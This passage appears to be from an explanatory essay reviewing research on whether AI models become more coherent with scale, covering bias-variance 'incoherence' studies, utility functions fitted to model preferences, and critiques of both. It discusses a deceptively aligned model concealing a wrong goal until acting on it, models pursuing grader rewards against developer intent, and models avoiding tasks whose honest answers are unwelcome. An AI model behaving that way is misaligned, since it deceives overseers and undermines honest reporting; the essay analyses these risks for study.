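| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 in 96% of runs, 2 in 2%, −2 in 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

The last model is nearly always right but has the highest possible incoherence, because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors, not their number.

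For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula in which bias is the loss of the model's averaged prediction and variance is how far individual predictions are from that average. For coding tasks, they treated each run as a list of passed and failed tests. They usually collected at least 30 runs per question.

In summer 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about disconnection in almost every run, though they picked that example for its high variance.

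### Length, difficulty and size

The clearest result is that, on every task, models were more incoherent on questions that they reasoned about for longer or that took them more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more scattered. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible, in which case the effect might come from the questions rather than the models.

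The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. As the Qwen3 models grew, incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on those was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent even on the hardest group.

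A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that these results tended to contradict the claim that larger models are more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that two of its three settings showed a clear rise in incoherence. But one was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence, and the other used tiny networks trained on an artificial task. The evidence from language models is mixed, and the study's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

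The survey also shows how loosely people use "coherence". A commenter on the post agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, in the sense that its parts work together less well. But Google is also far more capable now, so a system can become less coherent in this sense without becoming less able to achieve its goals.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

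The artificial task is the most relevant to mesa-optimisation. Hägele and colleagues chose a function shaped like a long, narrow valley in four dimensions and had a hand-written optimiser descend it in steps of fixed length. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step, written out in digits, from the current position. They let each transformer take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended up from the lowest point.

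Bias and variance both fell as the transformers grew, but bias fell much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, and a larger one has 0.4 and 0.5. The error drops from 5 to 0.9, while incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, rises from 20 to 56 per cent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

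In this experiment, unlike the others, the transformers always chose their most probable token. The variance therefore measures how much the end points differed between starting points, not how much a model's behaviour varied when it repeated a task.

Hägele and colleagues describe the experiment in their summary as essentially training a "mesa-optimizer". That description is doubtful under the structural definition. The function being minimised was the same throughout, so a transformer could copy the optimiser by learning which direction goes with which position, without representing the function or comparing possible steps.

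### Scattered errors in a system with a goal

A beginner at darts may aim at the bullseye with every throw and hit a different part of the board each time. The errors would be nearly all variance, but they would come from limited ability rather than from changes in the player's goal. Limited ability can also cause bias, as when a player aims at the bullseye but always throws to the left of it. The forum post made this point about bias in the small transformers. They had obviously not acquired a wrong goal, so the post argued that the way their errors changed with size is almost no evidence about a superintelligent system that might have one.

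Sohl-Dickstein answered that everyone expects models to become more accurate, and that the study examines what kinds of errors remain. Developers work hard to reduce the total error but don't specifically try to change how it divides into bias and variance. Trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, so he trusts measurements of this kind more than thought experiments. He also argued that if a powerful model's unintended goals differed between runs, it would at least not pursue any one of them consistently.

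A commenter who defended the study argued that a very capable system with one wrong objective should usually know the best way to achieve it, and would use it each time. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a model is not such a system.

That inference is reasonable when a task gives a model with the wrong objective a chance to pursue it, but a science exam hardly does. A deceptively aligned model would have no reason to get the questions wrong on purpose, so its errors would come from ignorance and could be as scattered as any other model's. Sohl-Dickstein is right that a scheming model would fail consistently once it acted on its goal, but until then, as the forum post pointed out, it would look friendly and incoherent.

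Varied behaviour can also be the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time. Another commenter noted that unpredictability is also an advantage in many economically important situations.

Hägele and colleagues expect one kind of consistent failure to remain. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They thought the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but feared it would dominate wherever developers specify rewards badly. A model with a large grader gap could fail this way, by reliably doing what its grader rewards even when the developers don't want it.

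### Fitting a utility function to choices

The questions in the second test have no right answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two possible outcomes to a model, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which it preferred. The model had to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers tested 23 models using 500 outcomes, repeated the questions, and presented the options in both orders.

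They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose three outcomes x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose x over y 84 per cent of the time, y over z equally often, and x over z 98 per cent of the time. If it really chose x over z only half the time, these utilities would be a poor description of it.

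The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Those models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three random choices between these pairs have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model without preferences would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time.

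Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value larger models put on a gamble was closer than smaller models' to the average of the values they put on its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge with scale.

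### Wording, order and several rankings

A critic who reran part of the study found that the model's choice depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness (option A) and receiving $30 (option B), it had a 68 per cent chance of taking the money. With the options swapped, it almost always saved the person. Averaging the two orders gives about a 66 per cent preference for saving the person, although the model did not choose at that rate in either order. The study's first author tried the prompt and reported that the model always saved the person.

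Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that a model with no preference may always answer "A". Each option then wins in one of the two orders, so the average is correctly 50 per cent. This works for true indifference, but it can't show whether the model understood the question as the researchers did.

The critic suspected that it hadn't. GPT-4o-mini explained its choice as though it were picking the more welcome of two pieces of news, and gave no sign of recognising that taking the money would leave someone to die. When the critic stated that only one of the two things would happen, the model saved the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever option came first. The new wording also greatly weakened preferences between people of different religions and nationalities. The study had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The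 first author later said that letting models reason before answering brought such ratios much closer to one.

Even with a fixed wording, a model's choices may not come from one ranking. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Its most frequent choices therefore form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

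*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking of the options could explain the choices of seven models with downloadable weights. The models' preferences sometimes formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Noise around a single ranking couldn't explain these cycles, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about whom a runaway car should hit, but its choices between jokes needed the equivalent of about three. Qwen 3.6 35B needed nearly three for the car and one for the jokes. The researchers say that the rankings describe the models' behaviour and aren't evidence about the mechanisms behind it.

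*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models' preferences by improving one option in stages. For example, the option might start as a slightly cleaner river and end as a perfectly clean one, and a coherent model should choose it more often at each stage. Models were less coherent than the 2025 study had suggested, and reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model scored 58.2 per cent with reasoning on, while two larger versions scored 54.1 and 41.3 per cent with it off.

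### Choices that models have to act on

The basic finding nevertheless held up in a better test. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions from the website Quora and doing professional work from 44 occupations. As in the 2025 study, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. Most of the preferences were mundane, such as avoiding long alphabetical sorting, but all 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

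This replication answers the objection that models only state preferences and never act on them. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers ranked models by a general capability index, and more capable models may also have had more or better post-training.

A persistent objective should also affect how a model does other tasks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They also had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

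Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged more effort. The models did worse work when a win would fund something plainly harmful, but their own rankings of the other outcomes made no detectable difference. This is strong evidence against reading the fitted utilities as goals that models pursue whenever they get the chance.

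### How both trends can hold

Hägele and colleagues measured how a model's mistakes are distributed on tasks with a right answer, whereas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices are consistent with each other when there is no right answer. A larger model's preferences could therefore become more coherent while its errors become less coherent. For example, it could rank 500 outcomes without contradicting itself and still get a hard physics problem wrong in five different ways.

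A model's measured incoherence can rise while its answers become more consistent in the ordinary sense, even when both are calculated from the same answers. The model in the last row of the first table has an incoherence of 1, but any two of its answers agree about 92 per cent of the time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the raw data from "The Hot Mess of AI" and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

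They also objected that varied answers may reflect an ambiguous question or a lack of any preference. In an earlier experiment that they cite, GPT-4o had to choose which country's citizens to save. When it was allowed to give a neutral answer, it did so every time. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 clear questions, most of them about serious matters, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model grouped the answers into positions, treating two positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This doesn't prove that those models are coherent, because the test detects only glaring contradictions.

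Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow, often harmful material were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. These versions all came from the same network, so the change in consistency came from training rather than size. Mixing ordinary data into the training of two politically slanted versions restored their consistency. However, the two least consistent versions had also become worse at arithmetic, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency.

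Training can also make a model more consistent. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some developers directly train models to behave the same way when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. It also cites an experiment on OLMo-2-32B, an open model that had learned in pretraining to represent how good or bad things are. That representation hardly affected the model's choices until later training on people's preferences. A rise in consistency from one generation of models to the next may therefore come as much from such training as from scale.

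### Consistent behaviour without search

Neither measure shows what algorithm a model runs. A program that stored a score for each of the 500 outcomes and always picked the one with the higher score would have perfectly consistent preferences and fit a utility function exactly, but it would not meet the 2019 definition. Conversely, a chess program that examined random lines of play until its time ran out would be searching for a win, yet in difficult positions it could make a different mistake in every game.

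Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and the probes worked better in larger models. But a learned heuristic for judging outcomes would produce the same result, as would accurate predictions of what people tend to prefer.
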